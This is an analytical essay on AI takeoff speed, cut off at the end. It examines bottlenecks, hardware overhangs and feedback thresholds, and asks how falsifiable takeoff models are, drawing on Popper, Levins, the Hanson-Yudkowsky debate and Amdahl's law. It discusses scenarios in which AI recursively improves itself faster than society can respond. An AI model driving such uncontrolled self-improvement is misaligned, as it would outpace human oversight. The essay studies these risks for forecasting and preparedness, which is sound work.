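# Generality and falsifiability in AI takeoff arguments about bottlenecks, overhangs and thresholds

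## Takeoff and the three mechanisms it is said to depend on

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human-level research ability to AI far beyond that level. Takeoff speed refers to how long this transition takes. No takeoff has happened yet, and people who study AI disagree about whether one would last weeks, years or decades. The length matters because a society can notice and repair problems over ten years, but mostly can't in four months.

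The case for a short takeoff starts from the fact that AI research is intellectual work, so a system good enough at it can help build its successor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the older name "intelligence explosion" for the fast case, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of the code the company approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own, and code is only part of research, but it makes this feedback more than hypothetical.

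Writers measure takeoff over different intervals. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy starts earlier. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His simulation gives a median of 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. Both figures describe the same simulated worlds, but takeoff is more than a year slower by the research measure, because AI probably reaches the 20 percent threshold sooner in research and the measurement therefore starts earlier.

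### Speed, discontinuity and impact

A discontinuity is a jump above the extrapolated trend, measured in years of progress at the past rate. If a test score has risen by 10 points a year and a new system scores 50 points above the trend line, the discontinuity is five years.

A takeoff can be very fast without containing a sudden jump. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the usual model of self-improving AI as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. At r = 1, growth is exponential. If r = 2 and A starts at 1, growing at first by 10 percent a year, A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, and 100 about eleven months after that. The same equation applies throughout, and the curve is smooth even where it becomes extremely steep. The equation sends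 A to infinity in year ten, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real process to follow it that far. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a commentary on Davidson's report, makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slope has no sudden steps but is still too steep to ski.

Whether an observer records a jump depends on the trend they extrapolate. Someone who fitted an exponential to the first five years of that curve would expect a value of about 3.5 in year nine. On finding 10, they would report a discontinuity equal to more than seven years of progress at the fitted rate, whereas someone who had guessed the right equation would report none. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* sets a stricter test, which requires an actual jump in capability, or in its rate of change, as one mode of growth replaces another. By that test, guns were continuous, since they began worse than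 crossbows and improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Powered flight was discontinuous, partly because so few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between gliding and flying.

Capabilities and their effects on the world can also grow at different speeds. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by how long growth in world output takes to rise from, say, 5 percent a year to 30 percent, but noted that AI could improve explosively while output lagged far behind. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from the change and could complete it within a year by making it a priority, whether or not they actually do. The lag can be dangerous when it is longer for some uses of AI than for others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus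 spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject the vaccine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that AI might get rapidly better at the narrow job of optimising AI research without getting much better at most economically valuable work. Flat economic statistics are therefore weak evidence against a takeoff inside a few companies.

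### Bottleneck, overhang and threshold

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however much the other inputs grow. In a bakery with one oven, extra bakers add little bread. In AI research, the bottleneck may be compute, the computing hardware on which researchers try out their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, the compute that trains new systems and the compute that runs AI researchers as other candidates. Time can also be a bottleneck, because a large training run can take three months or more and extra researchers don't shorten it.

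An overhang is a stock of a usable resource that present systems do not exploit and later ones could exploit quickly. In the standard case, described in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software, so the first such system soon has many copies. A calculation by Chan and colleagues suggests how large an overhang could be. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. They put a researcher's working day at about 500,000 tokens, the average that AI systems produced in research tasks of up to eight hours. The hardware could therefore run 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands of people the frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that a system with an expert's ability would cost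 about as much to run as today's systems do, and it does not show how much faster the research would go.

A threshold is a level of capability or of feedback strength at which the pattern of progress changes in kind. The usual comparison is a nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom sets off on average 0.9 others, a burst of 100 fissions shrinks to 90, then 81, and dies out. At 1.1, it grows to 110, then 121, and keeps growing until something stops it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a threshold of capability in 2008. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which he takes the gulf between humans and chimpanzees, who share most of their DNA, as a light hint that general intelligence becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". But a threshold need not produce a visible jump. If AI speeds up research a little, and then a little more, before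 it reaches human level, progress is already accelerating when AI gets there.

### How a bottleneck builds an overhang

These mechanisms are related. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers an argument then common among forecasters. They argued that hardware more powerful than the human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that someone would write human-level software within two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics mostly disputed the step from hardware to software, and the paper asks what follows if they are right.

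*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) outlines how takeoff depends on whether hardware or software is the scarce input. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI runs on about the largest machine its makers can afford, so they have little money left for further copies, and an intelligence explosion can go no faster than hardware grows. If software is scarce, hardware keeps improving for years after it has become good enough, so once somebody finds the missing insight there is room for many copies at once, or for faster or bigger versions. If the performance that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a ten-year wait leaves room for 32 copies at the original price of one, and a twenty-year wait leaves room for about a thousand.

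So a claim about a bottleneck implies a claim about an overhang. Someone who expects AI to arrive late because software is hard ought to expect a sharp takeoff. Sandberg concluded that a late but smooth takeoff is hard to defend coherently. If he is right, a forecaster can't choose the date and the speed separately, and the field has few such constraints.

Sandberg's reason for thinking software scarce also weakens this inference. He argues that insights come in series, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten. If that holds for people, it presumably holds for copies of an AI, and a large stock of idle hardware would then speed up research less than the number of copies suggests. More copies of the same system would not get around this problem, though faster or cleverer versions might. The hardware side of the argument also looks weak.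 AI companies now commit more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so their hardware is hardly idle, yet Chan and colleagues still calculate that it could run millions of AI researchers. That is possible because training a modern system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, whereas Sandberg's summary covers only the computation needed for running.

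### From Good to the software-only models

The idea of takeoff dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually cited as 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that this is certain. A machine that designs better machines might not set off an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

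In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement). Hanson opened with an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He then discussed Douglas Engelbart, who he thought had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced no one. Hanson attributed this to a bottleneck, since most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its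 next round of improvement. He expected an AI that rewrites its own algorithms either to stall or to accelerate out of control, because anything in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In a 2013 technical report, he recast the dispute as one about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", which is close to how economists now put it.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made a simpler argument for a gradual takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse form of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do cognitive work as well as human professionals) before anyone builds the real one, and the worse form will already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year.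 Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which recounts a 2021 exchange between the two men, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train AI to do all cognitive tasks than to do a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If human investment alone raises effective compute by half a factor of ten a year, the transition takes eight years. It takes five in his full simulation, where AI automates more and more of research and the economy along the way. When he varies the inputs over their uncertain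 ranges, the median is about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

The models of 2025 and 2026 mostly hold hardware fixed to test whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. Developers can use improved software in their research almost at once, whereas new chips require factories that take years to build. Eth and Davidson (2025) started by assuming that AI research is fully automated. Ord objects that recent models often track the efficiency of AI, so the number of AI workers explodes but their intelligence does not. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models both efficiency and capability, and finds that both must improve fast enough for acceleration to be self-sustaining. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour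 or compute. With his estimates of recent progress, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulated cases.

Two quantities recur in this work. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more researchers make half a percent more improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.5. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold, or by a factor of about two and a half each year. In these terms, a bottleneck is an elasticity that falls as the other inputs increase, and a feedback threshold is the point at which a combination of elasticities passes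 one. Elasticities describe overhangs less well, because an elasticity measures the effect of a small change in an input and an overhang is a very large change.

### What a model can answer for before the event

An AI takeoff has not happened yet and may happen only once, so nobody can repeat it to measure how often it is fast. A forecast that only the takeoff itself can confirm is no use to people preparing for it. They have to judge a takeoff model by its predictions about things they can observe earlier.

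Early on, this kind of accelerating growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. The curve that starts at 10 percent growth and reaches 100 shortly before year ten stands at 1.25 after two years, while an exponential with the same start stands at 1.22. After three years the values are 1.43 and 1.35. Measurements of AI capability are rough and could easily miss a gap of that size, yet when the steeper curve reaches 100, the exponential is at only 2.7. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that economists have validated growth models of this family only on growth of a few percent a year. They also find it hard to specify what observation would count as an intelligence explosion. They would have companies report early signs, including the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic efficiency gains.

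Models differ in how far such signs can test them. Eth and Davidson's condition applies after AI research is fully automated, so data from before then can bear on its inputs but not on its conclusion. Tadepalli states his conditions as rates of progress that can be estimated today, but he has to assume that the relations behind those rates hold at every level of technology. Davidson's framework forecasts when AI could add 10 trillion dollars a year to world output, but not when AI will become superhuman at deception. Even his headline estimate, a median of three years between AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, is hard to falsify. If the gap turned out to be at least ten years, the estimate would look poor, but about one in seven of his simulated takeoffs lasts that long.

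## Two meanings of generality, and which one costs testability

Davidson's estimate is hard to falsify because his simulation allows so many different outcomes. A model can be general in scope, meaning that it applies to many cases, or in flexibility, meaning that it is compatible with many outcomes. A law about all planets has a wider scope than a law about Mars, and a forecast of "between one and thirty years" is more flexible than a forecast of "about three". Flexibility makes a model harder to test, while wide scope makes it easier to test because there are more cases in which the model could be wrong.

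### What a theory rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper worked this out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1935 and in English in 1959. He used the term "potential falsifiers" for the observations that would contradict a theory. One theory is more falsifiable than another if it has all of the other's potential falsifiers and more.

A statement is more testable when it has wider scope or greater precision. Popper illustrates this with the statement that all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles. If we restrict it to planets, its scope shrinks, and a comet on a long ellipse no longer refutes it. If we instead replace "circles" with "ellipses", it becomes less precise, because every circle is also an ellipse, and a planet on a long ellipse no longer refutes it. The statement that all planets move in ellipses has both the narrower scope and the lower precision,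 so it is the hardest of the four to refute.

Widening a claim's scope means adding further claims with "and", whereas making it more flexible means adding further possible outcomes with "or". The claim that AI will speed up research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is false if it fails at any one of them. The claim that research will speed up, continue as before, or slow down can't be false. Some pairs of claims can't be ranked by testability in this way. Some results would refute an exact forecast for one company but not a loose forecast for the whole industry, and others would do the reverse, so a narrower claim isn't automatically more testable.

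In *Science as Falsification*, Popper recalls that his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler for explaining practically everything in their fields. He came to see this as the theories' weakness. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. Freud's and Adler's theories could each explain both men. Takeoff arguments can have the same weakness. Someone convinced that AI progress feeds on itself can attribute a fast year to the feedback and say after a slow year that the feedback hasn't started yet.

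Popper also compared theories by how many observations it takes to refute them, which is useful for growth curves. An exponential can fit any two rising measurements, so it takes a third to refute the claim that growth is exponential. Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA^r, has one more adjustable number, r, and can fit any three rising measurements. Suppose capability stands at 1, 2 and 5 in successive years. An exponential through the first two values would have reached 4, so if the measurements are exact, growth isn't exponential. Ord's equation fits all three values with r at about 1.35. It would also have fitted a third value of 3, with r = 0, which means that capability grows by the same amount every year.

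But three measurements remove that freedom. With r at 1.35, the equation gives about 19 in the fourth year, and a measured value of 8 would refute it. An equation with adjustable numbers is therefore flexible only until data fix them, while a purely verbal claim that AI progress feeds on itself has no numbers to fix and stays flexible however many measurements are made.

Popper noted that if two theories' predictions differ by less than the measurement error, we can't tell them apart until we can measure more precisely. Theories that predict accelerating growth have this problem in the early part of the curve.

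### When wider scope costs precision

Scientists often say they have to give up other qualities to get generality, which may seem odd if scope helps testability. The best-known argument comes from the ecologist Richard Levins, whose *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) held that no model of a complex system can be as general, as realistic and as precise as possible all at once. Biologists could write down a hundred or so equations for a population, but they couldn't measure all the quantities in them, solve them or understand the solutions. Some therefore gave up generality and modelled a particular species in a particular place, which gave them precise predictions for that place. Others gave up realism and wrote simple general equations that left out much of the biology. Levins preferred to give up precision and ask only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

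Takeoff modellers face similar choices. Davidson's simulation includes many features of the economy, but he has to guess many of the inputs. Ord's equation is exact and could apply to almost any self-improving process, but it leaves out chips, data and staff. Sandberg's argument about scarce hardware and scarce software predicts only which of the two would make takeoff sharper.

Levins uses "generality" to mean scope, and his "precision" is much the same as Popper's. If he is right, widening a model's scope can make it less testable indirectly, by making it less precise. Suppose that one percent more researchers produce 0.5 percent more improvements at one AI company and 0.3 percent more at another. A model of the first company can use 0.5. A model of both has to use a range from 0.3 to 0.5, which makes it more flexible, unless it includes another variable that explains why the companies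 differ. Wider scope therefore reduces testability when the cases differ for reasons that nobody has modelled.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that the trade-off can be avoided. They defined one model as more general than another if it applies to more real systems (quoted in Plutynski 2006). A modeller can sometimes add a variable that makes a model more general and more realistic while its predictions stay exact. For example, a model of population growth that includes crowding also covers uncrowded populations as a special case. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, replied that they had misread Levins, whose thesis was about the practical work of building models. The two positions seem compatible, because a variable that would solve the problem may exist but not help a modeller who can't measure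 it.

In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009), the philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg separated the trade-offs that hold by logic from those that depend on the world. They distinguished the systems that a model could cover from the systems that actually exist. Suppose a modeller makes the example above more precise by narrowing the range from 0.3–0.5 to 0.4–0.5. The model then necessarily excludes some possible companies that it used to cover, but it excludes actual companies only if some of them lie between 0.3 and 0.4. The actual cases matter for testing a takeoff model, because only they can supply data.

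A model with no particular subject can also look as if it has wide scope. *What are General Models About* distinguishes general models, which apply to many real systems, from generic ones, which show how a type of process works without describing any particular instance. The nuclear chain reaction is a generic model when people use it to explain takeoff. It shows why a threshold matters, but doesn't provide a multiplication factor for any AI company. To treat it as a general model, someone would have to say what corresponds to the neutrons and measure it.

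Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, complains that philosophers have focused on what models represent and neglected the practical trade-offs modellers face. The trade-off in the title, between experiment and applicability, is familiar in AI, where researchers can run many controlled experiments on small systems but have to argue separately that the results apply to the largest ones. Rice finds no strict limit here and concludes that the best compromise depends on context.

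Levins's remedy was to build several models with different simplifications and trust the results they share. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, reads Levins's article as mainly a justification of this practice. The practice works only to the extent that the simplifications differ. Most recent takeoff models use the same family of equations, borrowed from growth economics. If three of them imply that software progress could accelerate without more hardware, that shared result may come from the equations they have in common.

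### What a hit and a miss are worth

Bayes' rule can quantify the penalty for flexibility. After an observation, the odds between two models equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

Suppose two models forecast next year's growth in AI capability, and the possible growth rates fall into five bands. The flexible model gives each band a probability of 0.2. The specific model gives 0.7 to one band and 0.075 to each of the other four. If growth lands in the specific model's favoured band, the odds shift towards that model by a factor of 3.5 (0.7/0.2). If growth lands in any other band, they shift towards the flexible model by a factor of about 2.7 (0.2/0.075). Someone who started with even odds would give the specific model a probability of 78 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

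The specific model gains more from a hit than it loses from a miss, so it can be somewhat overconfident and still gain on its rival. If both models make a new forecast every year, this happens in the long run as long as the outcome falls in the band to which the specific model gives a 70 percent probability more than about 44 percent of the time.

The flexible model is testable too, but it needs more data. If all five bands really are equally likely, as it claims, the specific model will typically have two hits and eight misses after ten independent forecasts, which moves the odds against it by a factor of about 200. Forecasts of yearly quantities before takeoff can be tested this way, but a wide spread of probabilities over the length of takeoff can't, because a takeoff that happens once supplies only one observation.

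People who make broad claims usually don't attach probabilities to them, which lets them take too much credit. Someone who would count growth in any of the five bands as a success for their theory is treating each band as if they had given it a probability of one, so their probabilities add up to five. If they had to divide a total probability of one among the bands beforehand, they could claim a large success in one band only by accepting a failure if growth fell in another.

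### What several paths buy

Breadth can still be useful because a fast takeoff might happen in more than one way. Suppose five independent mechanisms could each produce one, and each has a 10 percent chance of operating. The chance that none operates is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one operates is 41 percent. A forecaster who studied only one mechanism could get its probability exactly right and still miss most of the risk.

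Combining the mechanisms also makes the claim hard to refute. If someone proves that one mechanism can't work, the total probability falls only from 41 to 34 percent. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument has this form. He conceded that he could have told a simpler story by relying only on the threshold of human intelligence, but he preferred to give many reasons why growth might turn sharply upward, not all of which had to be true.

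The 41 percent figure assumes that the five mechanisms are independent. Suppose instead that they all require AI that can do research without close supervision, that there is a 25 percent chance of getting such AI, and that each mechanism has a 40 percent chance of operating if we get it. Each mechanism still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one operates is now only 23 percent. The shared requirement also makes the claim easier to test, since evidence that AI can't do research unsupervised would count against all five mechanisms. Someone who argues from many paths should therefore say what the paths have in common, which is usually the best thing to measure first.

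### Which premise failed

Even a specific prediction rarely tests one idea by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that deriving a prediction from a physical theory also requires auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the instruments. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951, and it is now known as the Duhem-Quine problem.

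Suppose a researcher believes that AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate, and predicts that algorithms will improve faster once AI writes most of a company's code. The prediction also assumes that writing code was holding research back, that the company has enough computing power to try out the extra ideas, and that the measure of progress is good. If algorithms don't improve faster, the researcher can blame any of these assumptions instead of the original belief.

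The failure should count more against the main idea when the auxiliary assumptions are more secure. Suppose the researcher gives the main idea and each of the three auxiliary assumptions a probability of 80 percent, treats them as independent, and expects to see acceleration only if all four are true. The failed prediction then lowers the probability of the main idea only from 80 to 66 percent. If each auxiliary assumption had a probability of 95 percent instead, the same failure would lower the main idea to 36 percent. It is therefore useful to check the auxiliary assumptions separately before running the test. The same applies to broad claims on the other side, such as the view of AI as a "normal technology" that society will take decades to absorb.

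Scientists can be right to blame an auxiliary assumption when a prediction fails. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside its orbit. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity.

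The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew a rule from cases like these. A repair is legitimate if the repaired theory predicts something new, and it succeeds if some of those predictions turn out to be true. By this rule, Vulcan was a legitimate repair that failed. It would have become illegitimate if astronomers had then said that the planet was invisible and had no other effects.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated the growth of hardware to predict when human-level AI would arrive. According to Yudkowsky, that date had more or less come by 2008, and supercomputers were even larger than Moravec had expected, but there was no human-level AI. A defender could reply that the hardware was ready and software was the scarce input. This reply passes Lakatos's test because it implies that there will be enough hardware to run many copies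 of the software when it arrives, which Moravec's forecast did not imply.

Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI's machines could run millions of AI researchers fits that prediction, but it is weak evidence for it. Training takes so much computing power that the same machines could run many copies of the trained model whether or not software was the scarce input.

Lakatos set no deadline for confirming a repair's new predictions. In most sciences that is a minor weakness, but it is serious if those predictions all concern the takeoff itself.

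### Testing near and applying far

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in December 2008. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson recommended testing an idea on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones. When companies asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but that any doubts about the markets should be settled elsewhere. Companies should first try them on questions that allow many similar forecasts over a short time and comparison with other methods. Likewise, someone who explains the great empty regions of the universe by a new kind of matter should look for that matter somewhere closer. He thought new mechanisms were far too easy to invent, so people studying things they know little about should rely on ideas that have already worked elsewhere. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he had said that he drew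 such ideas from the economics of growth.

This amounts to a demand for scope. An idea that applies only to AI takeoff can't be tested before takeoff, whereas one that also covers ordinary research, chip-making or the growth of firms can. One reader objected that Newton and Einstein did the opposite, by testing their theories on distant objects before applying them nearby. But Hanson uses "near" to mean a subject people know a lot about, and astronomers had centuries of accurate records of the planets. Another reader raised a more serious problem for forecasting, which is that a test on recent events may only pick up a passing pattern. The tester therefore also needs some reason to think the pattern will last.

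Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. If they didn't, the same might be true of observers of AI, and people who accept only tested ideas would then miss it.

In his fuller reply the next day, Yudkowsky accepted that ideas should fit history where possible, but pointed out that several different ideas usually fit the same history. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It could be a simple function of time, the result of exponentially growing investment with diminishing returns, or a function of how much thinking researchers do at the speed of human brains. All three explanations fit the record, but they imply different outcomes if the researchers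 had been running on the latest chips, which is the case that matters for takeoff. If Moore's law depends only on time, nothing changes, but if it depends on how much thinking researchers do, progress speeds up enormously.

Yudkowsky made a related criticism of growth economics. One well-known model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If people combine ideas three at a time, 100 ideas give 161,700 possible combinations, so there will always be more ideas than people to explore them. Yudkowsky noted that the economists went on to use only this conclusion. If the model fits the data, the fit supports that conclusion but not the combinatorial story behind it, since any other story with plenty of ideas would fit equally well.

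Hanson answered that he wasn't asking for proof. He wanted ideas that hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing with one another and with data, and he saw no reason to trust untested ones merely because they were convenient. Yudkowsky then turned to Hanson's 1998 paper on economic growth with machine intelligence, which made machine workers steadily cheaper but left out the possibility that they might think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as tested. Hanson defended using a single quantity for labour that combines the number of workers with their speed. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many people don't achieve what the original number would in a hundred times as many years. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed and the number of workers differently.

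Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about a different problem. Hanson's rule protects against ideas that nobody can test, and Yudkowsky's reply shows that an idea can pass many tests without becoming any better supported on the point in dispute. A test on familiar cases is useful only where the rival ideas disagree about those cases. Yudkowsky described such a test a day or so later, when he asked how the chip-maker Intel's progress would change if it had much more or much less computing power. If progress changed enormously, computers were driving their own improvement, but if it changed only a little, something else was. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky hadn't said where "a little" ends. An elasticity would answer him by putting a number on the effect.

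Yudkowsky listed several outcomes that would count against his theory. An AI that improves itself from a low level to that of a very clever human should not then stop. Programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly past human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. He thought it possible but unlikely that they could push one smoothly up to average human ability, and said this would count against his theory to some degree. The first two outcomes can't be observed until AI is at or beyond human level, so the theory is falsifiable but mostly not in time. The third can be tested earlier. Human researchers, with growing help from AI, have raised the ability of AI systems step by step for years, which looks more like the outcome he thought unlikely than like an AI improving itself from a low level.

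Another of his claims could be checked immediately. He expected improvements to stay inside a single AI partly because AI programs of different designs could hardly share what they had learned. His evidence was that developers at the time built their programs' contents themselves. Many developers now start from a trained model that another organisation has released. This weakens one of his reasons for expecting a fast takeoff to happen inside one system, though it doesn't refute a fast takeoff itself. Hanson's rule should produce this kind of correction, because the claim was about ordinary software development as well as takeoff.

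### Claims that matter before anyone can test them

Popper gave a falsifiability of zero to statements that only assert that something exists. "There is some way for AI to improve itself very quickly" is a statement of this kind. A single success would prove it, but no failure can refute it, because a way may still exist even if nobody has found one by 2050. That does not make the claim false. Popper pointed out that the less a statement rules out, the more probable it is as a matter of logic, so anyone who wants a claim that is both probable and testable has to compromise.

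A broad claim can matter to a decision even if nobody can test it first. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a badly handled fast takeoff, which would do 100 units of damage. The safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of that takeoff is above 2 percent, whether or not the claim can be tested. If five independent mechanisms each have a 10 percent chance of causing the takeoff, a safeguard that works against all of them addresses a 41 percent risk, while one designed for a single mechanism addresses a 10 percent risk. A broad claim can therefore justify general preparations, such as requiring companies to report early signs of acceleration. It is much less help in choosing between limits on computing power and limits on the use of AI in research, because that choice depends on which mechanism is at work.

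Hanson also answered this sort of reasoning, using the example of a company that wants a million dollars and has studied many models of demand for its product. In about half of them, demand grows slowly and the investors lose most of their money. In the other half, it grows explosively and they make billions. Even a 0.1 percent chance of a 5 billion dollar profit would make the investment worth 5 million on average. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many models allow it. He added that nations and species also have complex dynamics, but few of them ever grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long.

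The objection is sound against anyone who gets a probability by counting models. But it doesn't show that the probability of a fast takeoff is below 2 percent, because firms, nations and species have never been able to copy their best researchers for the cost of running a computer. Whether that difference is large enough to justify setting aside the historical record depends on quantities that people can measure now, such as how much research speeds up when the number of researchers rises and computing power stays the same.

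## Bottlenecks, from a general expectation to an estimated quantity

If an AI company gains researchers but no additional computing power, its research will speed up until another input runs short. The broadest bottleneck argument is that some other input will always run short. Electricity and computers took decades to change how people live because much work remained after they were invented, and on this view AI will also take decades.

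The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in an April 2025 essay. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) quotes their complaint that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species". In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from invention to effect into four stages: somebody develops a capability, somebody builds a product on it, individuals start to use the product, and the rest of society adapts.

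In September 2025 the two men answered their readers in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reduced their thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They called this a very weak claim and acknowledged that many readers find it almost tautological. They defended it on the grounds that people who expect superintelligence reject it, and argued that two worldviews can contradict each other even if each seems tautological to the people who hold it.

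That is a good reason to state the view, but not a way to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor also rule out much of the obvious evidence, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would count as evidence for or against their thesis. When interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, they suggested that anyone won over by the disappointment might not have understood them. Their position is consistent, but it leaves adoption as the main evidence, and they give no rate of adoption that would prove them wrong. They report that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after the release, but they don't say what percentage would have been too high. They predict that the world in 2027 will be pretty much like 2025, and they decline to describe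 2035.

They do make two concrete predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both can be tested before any takeoff, once the two sides agree on what "meaningfully" means and which simple tools the human forecasters may use. But if either prediction failed, it would refute only a side premise, that there are few real tasks in which human limitations matter much, and adoption could still be slow.

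In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. They doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think external bottlenecks limit building powerful AI as well as deploying it. The bottlenecks to building it are inputs such as computing power and staff, and people can at least try to measure how much those matter.

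### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to quantify a bottleneck comes from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of it. If AI does that part instantly, ten days remain, so the project finishes ten times as fast. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, its part takes nine days and the project takes 19, which is 5.3 times as fast. Making that AI infinitely fast would less than double the project's speed. Extending AI's share from 90 to 99 percent of the work can do much more, because it raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100.

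The share has to be a share of time, which Anthropic's report that AI writes over 80 percent of its approved code doesn't give. If writing code takes up 30 percent of a project's time, making that step instant makes the project at most 1.4 times as fast, even when AI writes all the code. A company could measure this share before a takeoff by recording how long each stage of its projects lasts. It could then predict the speed-up from automating one stage and check whether it happened.

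Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays as it is. This is reasonable for a computer program, but a research team can reorganise. If coding takes no time and experiments are slow, the team might write much more code to cut down on experiments, by simulating them or stopping the hopeless ones early. Economists have a formula that allows for this kind of substitution.

### Labour, compute and the height of the ceiling

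The formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

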